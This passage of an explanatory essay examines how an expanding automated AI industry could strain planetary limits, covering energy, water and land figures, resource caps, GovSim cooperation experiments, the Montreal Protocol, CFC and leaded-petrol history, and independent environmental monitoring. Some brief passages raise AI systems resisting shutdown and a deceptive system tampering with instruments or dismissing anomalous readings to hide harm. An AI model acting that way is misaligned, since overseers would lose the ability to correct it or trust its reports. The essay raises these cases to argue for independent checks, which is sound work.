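Another premise is that machines need different surroundings from people. Chipmakers melt silicon at about 1,400°C, finished chips run best cool, and oxygen and moisture corrode metal. But factories already create the conditions they need indoors, and filling a building with nitrogen is far easier than removing 1,200 trillion tonnes of oxygen from the atmosphere. Machines would also shed heat less easily on a hotter planet, so their needs would partly match people's. They are therefore more likely to ruin the air through neglect than to deliberately change it.

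The hardest premise to defend is that no control could hold back this process forever. A proof would have to cover every possible control, including ones designed by a superintelligence. Landry and Ellen can reply that the controls would be made of the same changing machines. But even if control eventually failed, that might take a century or a million years, and people could do a great deal in a million years. The theory gives good reason to worry about competing factories that copy themselves, but it does not prove that a safe machine industry is impossible.

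### What AI uses now and what it could take

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.6% of the world's total. AI's share is uncertain because companies rarely report it. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in 2025 that it could approach half of data centres' use by the end of that year, which would be less than 1% of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) put data centres' yearly water consumption, including water used by the power plants that supply them, at about 560 billion litres, roughly 0.015% of the fresh water people withdraw.

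The table compares these amounts with what 12 TW of solar-powered computing would require. In the earlier example, 12 TW is the most that solar power could supply within the worldwide heat limit of 0.1 W/m². The larger figures are rough calculations that assume today's technology.

| Resource | Data centres now | 12 TW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 485 TWh | 105,000 TWh, over three times the world's total |
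| Fresh water per year | 0.6 cubic kilometres | 140 cubic kilometres, about 3.5% of withdrawals |
| Land, if solar panels supplied all the power | 1,400 square kilometres, slightly less than Greater London | 300,000 square kilometres, the size of Italy |
| Copper for the panels and their wiring | under 1.5 million tonnes | 240 million tonnes, ten years of mining |
| Silver for the panels | under 3,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes, nearly all known reserves |

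The land figures are for panels with no gaps between them, and real solar farms take up several times as much space. A silver shortage would probably not stop the industry, since panel makers can use copper instead and some already do. Dry cooling or seawater could replace most of the fresh water.

If data centres' electricity use doubled every year and all of it came from solar panels, the panels would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland in about 13.5 years. By the figures used earlier, the heat from these panels would then warm the planet by about 1.6 K. If the industry built on farmland first, it could therefore cause hunger before it caused ruinous heat.

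The pressure that data centres create today is mostly local. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. On PJM, the largest American power grid, the price that power plants receive for being available rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, and the grid's independent monitor named data centres as the main cause. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed less water. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, found that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects in the second quarter of 2025.

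These disputes support Jedlička's point that people resist. They also show the limits of resisting one site at a time, since a project that one town refuses can move to another. Critch and Russell say privacy laws may likewise determine where harmful programs run without stopping them.

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, tried to connect AI to global limits by adding data-centre pollution to World3, the computer model behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. The model responded as they expected, so it can be used to study such questions, but the result isn't a forecast because they chose the amount of extra pollution themselves.

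### Caps from post-growth economics

Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop treating economic growth as a goal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI built within an economy that aims at endless growth will learn to pursue growth too. The paper proposes that AI aim for "enough" instead, meeting several minimum needs at once without pushing any one to an extreme. Its guide is the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth that sets human needs as the minimum and planetary boundaries as the maximum.

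O'Neill and colleagues' most practical proposal is a cap on the resources AI may use, such as a limit on data centres' energy or a "compute budget". A cap deals with rebound, the tendency for efficiency to increase use. If a new chip halves the electricity needed for each task and customers then buy three times as much computing, total electricity use rises by half. A cap prevents that rise, while a tax on each unit of electricity only makes it less likely. They also suggest turning the leading AI companies into non-profits, or moving their research into an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to end the race between the companies.

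The cap could work without the rest of the programme, and people who favour growth could support it. Like any cap, it protects only if it covers everyone. If one country capped its data centres alone, the main effect would be to move them abroad. The idea of "enough" is harder to apply, because developers would have to build it into their systems, and those who didn't would grow faster.

### Experiments with shared resources

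*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents can keep to a shared limit that no one imposes. In its game, GovSim, five agents fish in the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that maximum. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, a full lake always refills. If each takes 12, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. In another version, the agents own factories that pollute a river.

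A run counts as a survival if the resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate, at 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the 15 models had no surviving runs, and several emptied the lake in the first month. When a newcomer that acted only for its own profit joined a settled group of GPT-4o agents, survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. The resource lasted an average of four months longer when each agent's memory included a sentence stating how much the group could take before the resource shrank. Piatti and colleagues describe this as getting agents to ask what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave agents the safe total, which many models could not calculate reliably, so it may have helped more by supplying that number than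 by prompting ethical reasoning. Either way, the result suggests that agents need to know the combined limit as well as their own.

These models are now old. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a version where agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and have to live under the result. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves if it runs out of savings. The table counts a group as surviving if it lasts 12 rounds without anyone starving, even if it has expelled members.

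| Supply of fish | Arrangement | Groups that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for all | No laws | 52.5% |
| Enough for all | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | No laws | 5.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% |
| Too little for all | No laws | 0% |
| Too little for all | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Too little for all | Laws by vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
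| Too little for all | Laws by vote, with a shared reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |
| Too little for all | One agent makes the laws | 15.0% |

The improvement with plentiful fish was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. Under scarcity, agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely voted for it when the ballot named the victim. With extended reasoning, all 11 surviving groups had expelled someone, whereas with a reserve, 10 of the 11 kept all five members by sharing it out. This difference matters more than the survival rate for people who depend on the same planet as AI systems, because the systems could stay within a limit by leaving people out. The total would therefore have to include a share that belongs to people and that the systems cannot vote away.

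In the standard game, each team consists of copies of one model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used the same design because differences in ability might lead some agents to dominate or exploit others. Competing companies would run different systems, so cooperation among them could be much harder than in these games.

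### The Montreal Protocol as a precedent

Governments have successfully limited an industrial harm worldwide before. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the first warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty has ended about 99% of the production and use of the substances it controls.

The economist Scott Barrett analysed the success of the Montreal Protocol in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). American government estimates put the benefits to the United States at about 170 times the costs under the treaty, and 65 times the costs if it cut CFCs without other countries. The United States was the largest producer, and it had no reason to wait for others. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which made staying outside costly. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply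 and money for new equipment.

The treaty's members could tighten its limits as evidence came in. In 2016 they extended it to cover some CFC substitutes that had turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Outsiders could also detect violations. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

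| Condition | CFCs | An automated AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | yes | yes for advanced chips today, but not once factories copy themselves |
| Substitutes | ready or nearly so | solar power can replace fossil fuel, but all energy use ends as heat |
| Acting alone pays | yes, for the largest producer | probably not for a country that fears losing a race |
| Exclusion from trade hurts | yes | yes, until the industry can make everything it needs |
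| Outsiders can detect cheating | yes, from the air | yes for large power plants, less easily for each system's share |
| Time to negotiate | 13 years from warning to treaty | in 13 years, an industry that doubles annually grows 8,000-fold |

Most of the conditions that favor an agreement on AI are temporary. An agreement would be much easier to reach and enforce while a handful of companies make the necessary chips than after machines can build their own factories.

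### Enforcement, cost and a single dominant system

Enforcement is the most serious practical difficulty. One system that ignores its limit of 0.005 K hardly matters at first, but if its heat output doubles every year, after ten years it is on course to cause 5 K of warming alone, as much as the 1,000 systems in the first example. Inspectors could overlook many small breaches as long as they stopped every case of runaway growth. This is easier than policing every breach, because an industry of several terawatts needs mines, power plants and large areas of land that are visible by satellite. Critch and Russell also want companies to report how much computing they use, as they already report their finances, and regulators to be able to study how systems interact worldwide. All of these measures depend on a way to shut down a system that refuses to comply, and a superintelligence might be able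 to resist.

Critics also object that a cap would delay medicines, cheap energy and an escape from poverty. It would certainly sacrifice some benefits, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Letting systems trade allowances would reduce the loss, since those doing the most valuable work could buy from the rest. A shared limit also puts each company at less of a disadvantage than voluntary restraint, because its rivals have to slow down too. The harder dispute is over who gets the allowances. If governments gave them to the companies that already use the most energy, poorer countries would have to buy allowances in order to develop.

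Some people expect one system to become dominant enough to solve the problem, but this would help people only if the damage also hurt that system's owner. In the earlier example, a single owner of all 1,000 systems would stop because it would earn 1,000 points and bear 3,000 points of damage. It could also hold any smaller systems to a limit. But machines can work in heat that kills people, so a dominant system that didn't care about people might let the planet get far hotter than they could bear.

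Rehm's game offers a small piece of evidence on the same question. When one agent could impose any valid law without a vote, only 15% of the groups survived. Removing disagreement did not ensure that the agent chose good laws or made them in time. Dominance would also take time to achieve, and while several systems were still competing for it, each would have the strongest reason to grow as fast as it could.

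## Whether slow harm would be noticed in time

All five views depend on somebody foreseeing a harm or noticing it early. A system that cares about people will still release a harmful gas if it believes the gas is safe. An impact penalty depends on the system's estimate of its own impact, and a verifier can check a plan only for effects that are in its model. A system that asks permission has to recognize that an action might be harmful before it can ask about it, and a shared limit fails if nobody can tell that the total has passed it.

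Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), two products of the last century, did worldwide harm for decades before people stopped using them. Thomas Midgley of General Motors had a large part in developing both, according to Michigan Public (2021).

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Early refrigerators used gases that could burn, corrode metal or poison people. CFCs did none of these things, because they hardly react with anything. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* reports that Freon, the best-known brand, had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938, and that by 1968 people were buying 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year.

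In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere, in an amount roughly equal to all that industry had ever made. Almost nothing was removing them, but Lovelock wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would break up in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. They estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years and that, if releases continued at the same rate, concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times their existing level.

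Chemists had known since the 1930s that chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone, so someone could have seen the danger of CFCs about forty years before anyone did. But that would have required asking where these apparently harmless gases ended up, and nobody was responsible for doing so.

Molina and Rowland correctly predicted the cause of ozone loss but not where it would be worst. Their calculations covered only reactions between gases, and they warned that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Reactions on polar cloud particles later turned out to cause the ozone hole. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, criticised the habit of treating models of a single latitude, 30° north, as estimates for the whole world. Those models had suggested that ozone would change little for at least a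 decade.

British scientists began measuring ozone in Antarctica in 1957–58, and the spring values started falling in the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. The decline therefore went on for about ten years before anyone reported it.

NASA's team noticed the low satellite readings in 1984, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, although in the popular version of the story NASA's software rejected them as errors and nobody there noticed. The software did flag readings below 180 Dobson units, because no earlier reading had been below 200. In August 1984, when the team began processing the data for October 1983, it noticed a jump in flagged readings. It compared them with readings from the South Pole, the only Antarctic ground data then publicly available as it came in. Those showed about 300 units,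 but they were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. By December the team trusted its satellite enough to submit the result to a conference, but the British paper came out first, in May 1985.

A RealClimate post attributes the delay in discovering the ozone hole mainly to poor communication between research groups. A commenter on the post adds that the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low ozone readings from 1982 at a conference in 1984, where others told him to check his instrument's calibration.

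The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, before the ozone hole was discovered, based only on the prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. A worldwide treaty followed in 1987 and required CFC production to end by 2010, but the ozone layer is still decades from full recovery.

### Leaded petrol

People knew from the start that the lead in petrol was poisonous. In the 1920s, workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill from tetraethyl lead, which companies added to petrol to make engines run better. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died, but production resumed after a short pause.

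Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave a remarkably accurate warning in April 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes him as saying that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government woke up to it. By the 1970s, almost all petrol in the world contained lead, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). (UNEP is the United Nations' environment programme.)

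Lead's harm was hard to see because it was spread thinly across many children. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* explains that children usually show visible symptoms only above about 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level that American health officials once used as their threshold for concern. Most children were far below that. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared the lead in children's teeth with their test results and found that children with more lead did worse even when they had no symptoms.

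By the late 1970s, there was hardly anyone in the United States unexposed to lead to compare exposed children with. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that in a survey from 1976 to 1980, 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. It puts the preindustrial level at about 0.016. A doctor who judged a child's blood by what was normal at the time would have found nothing wrong.

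*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. Testing one person could not reveal a loss this small, because scores differ between people by far more. Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, points out that a loss too small to matter clinically in one child can be a heavy burden on a population. The total is an estimate, since researchers have to separate the effect of lead from that of poverty and other pollution.

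Until the 1960s, much of the research on the health effects of leaded gasoline came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. He argued that the lead in people's blood was mostly natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. When the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit in 1972, the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*.

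Phasing out leaded petrol helped quickly. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that in Shanghai, the share of children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8% in 1997, when the phase-out began, to 25.7% a year later. But 117 countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, and the last, Algeria, stopped only in July 2021.

| Stage | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
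|---|---|---|
| Use begins | about 1930 | 1922 |
| First clear warning | 1974 | 1925 |
| Strong evidence of the harm | 1985 | 1979 |
| Worldwide end of production or sale | 2010 | 2021 |
| Years from warning to end | 36 | 96 |

Lead is a more worrying precedent than CFCs. Governments agreed to limit CFCs a little over two years after the report from Antarctica, when they had evidence of dramatic ozone loss and substitutes were nearly available. Henderson's warning about lead followed several deaths, yet it had almost no effect for fifty years.

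### Catching an unreported source

Monitoring has also worked well, most clearly with the banned gas CFC-11. Its concentration in the air fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but after 2012 the decline slowed to about half that rate. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) inferred new production from measurements of the air, although countries had reported almost none since 2006.

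A slower decline could have meant that the stratosphere was destroying less CFC-11, so Montzka and colleagues looked for other evidence. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases common in emissions from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the increase.

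*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40 to 60% of the rise in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, so the air measurements gave a much better estimate of the total than the inspections did. By 2019 global emissions were back to about their level before the rise.

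This took about six years from the start of the increase to the fall, which was fast enough because the increase was modest and fairly steady. If the extra 13,000 tonnes had instead doubled every year, emissions in the sixth year would have been 416,000 tonnes higher, more than the world released at its peak in the late 1980s. Scientists would have noticed sooner, since the extra gas would have cancelled the normal decline by the third year, but they would still have had to find the source and get it closed while its emissions kept doubling.

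### How long a trend takes to show

Ozone, temperature and most other environmental measurements vary naturally, so a small trend stays hidden at first. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for how many years of monthly data it takes to detect a steady one:

n = [(3.3σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here ω is the trend per year, σ is the typical size of the monthly variation around it, and φ is the correlation between one month's variation and the next. When φ is high, unusual months come in runs, which are easy to mistake for a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as real when the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. With the factor of 3.3, a real trend passes this test 90% of the time.

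Suppose that a system's emissions reduce the ozone above a region by 0.5% a year, while natural variation is 10% from month to month and φ, the correlation between one month's variation and the next, is 0.5. Detecting the trend would then take about 23.5 years ((3.3 × 10/0.5 × √3)^(2/3)). By then the region would have lost nearly 12% of its ozone. Replacing or moving an instrument partway through can increase the detection time by 50% or more, because the resulting shift in its readings may look like part of the trend or hide it.

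Now suppose that the loss is again 0.5% in the first year, but the amount lost doubles every year.

| End of year | Total loss, steady trend | Total loss, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 63.5% |
| 8 | 4.0% | everything |
| 23 | 11.5% | – |

The second process would take less than 23 years to notice. Yearly averages of these data vary by nearly 5%, so a drop of about 15% would probably stand out, and the drop would reach that size in the fifth or sixth year. People would then have two or three years to confirm the finding, identify the cause and stop it. With CFCs, more than two years passed between the report of the ozone hole and the signing of the treaty, and factories went on making the gases for more than two decades after that.

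Halving the noise with better instruments would reduce the detection time for the steady trend from 23 years to about 15, but it would give only about one more year of warning for the process that doubles. Measuring the cause of a harm can reveal it much sooner than measuring its effect. The fluoride process for making cement would add about 32 parts per trillion of carbon tetrafluoride to the air each year. Existing networks can measure similar gases to within about half a part per trillion, so they would detect the leak within a month or two, while its effect on global temperature would stay hidden for decades.

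Temperature is an especially late alarm for a fast-growing industry, because the oceans delay most of the warming.

### What machine-learned forecasts can see

AI could shorten the delay in noticing slow harm. In 1984, different institutions held the British, Japanese and American ozone readings, and software that read all of them every day might have matched them within hours. A superintelligence might also have worked out from the lifetime of CFCs and the chemistry of chlorine that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, before anyone sold a refrigerator that used them.

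Weather forecasting shows some of what present AI systems can do. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and forecast the next state of the atmosphere without solving the physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its conventional model in February 2025, and says it is up to 20% better on many measures. NOAA introduced its own AI models in December 2025, and said the main one used a tiny fraction of the usual computing power but predicted hurricane strength less well.

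AI weather models do worst in conditions missing from their training data, which is when a warning about planetary harm would matter most. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all the strong hurricanes from a model's training data. The model then forecast the strongest storms as much weaker than they were. It did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean, because it could apply what it had learned from those in other oceans. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared several AI models with a physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate the records, and by more when the record was broken by a wider margin.

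The results for a warmer climate are more encouraging, at least for short forecasts. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow and colleagues (2024) started three models from the conditions of a world 2.9°C warmer. All three made useful forecasts, but two drifted back towards the cooler climate they had been trained on. Over decades, a drift like that would hide the change people were looking for. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines learned parts with physical equations, can simulate the present climate for decades, but its developers reported in 2024 that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates.

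Most of these weather models also have no input for the composition of the air, so adding carbon tetrafluoride would not change their forecasts. A superintelligence could presumably build much better models, including ones based on physics and chemistry. We can therefore infer little about its limits from these failures, but a good deal about the tools people would have for checking its work.

### Relying on the system's own reports

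If a superintelligence understood the atmosphere better than any scientist, people would ask it whether its plans were safe. If it said that a gas destroyed ozone, chemists could test the claim in a laboratory, but no single experiment could confirm that a new gas was harmless, because the harm might come from a reaction nobody had thought to test. People would therefore have to trust the system when it said a gas was safe, even though a mistake there would be more dangerous than a false alarm.

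Slow harm could go unreported even if the system never lied, because its goal might give it no reason to look for harm or to mention harm that nobody asked about. A deceptive system could adjust the instruments or dismiss an odd reading as a calibration error, the same explanation that scientists honestly gave Chubachi for his low ozone readings. A second AI system could check the first, but two systems trained on similar data might miss the same harm.

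### What independent measurement would require

A useful monitoring network would need instruments that the system being checked does not run, calibrate or repair. It would also need at least two groups using different methods, as the faulty readings from the South Pole showed. The raw data should be public, including readings the software rejects, so that outsiders can see a sudden rise in rejections. Staff could add false signals to some of the data to test whether an AI screening the data reports them.

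Unknown substances are harder to detect, because an instrument usually finds only what its operators have set it to look for. Stored air helps with this. Australian scientists have filled tanks with clean air at Cape Grim in Tasmania since 1978, and researchers have used them to reconstruct the history of gases that nobody was measuring when the tanks were filled. Broad chemical screening of fresh samples could catch an unfamiliar gas earlier. Both methods would show that a new gas was building up, but not whether it was harmful.

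Current atmospheric monitoring networks are good but have few stations. The two main networks for gases such as CFCs, one run by NOAA and the other by an international group of universities and agencies, supplied data from 13 surface sites for a study of the later fall in CFC-11. Few stations are close enough to industry in South Asia, Africa or South America to locate a source there, and scientists never identified where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from.

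Measurements from space are less secure. Salawitch and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Imminent Data Desert* that the ageing satellites that measure chlorine compounds and other gases in the stratosphere would probably fail years before any replacement could fly. Other old satellites measure the Earth's energy balance, which is the most direct check on added heat or lost sunlight.

Funding for monitoring is also uncertain. The US government's 2026 budget proposal would have closed the NOAA laboratory that measures carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. In January 2026, Congress preserved most of NOAA's research funding, and the station was still reporting in June. The whole monitoring effort costs very little compared with what companies spend on AI. If it lapsed for even a few years, an industry that doubled annually could go through most of its growth in that time.
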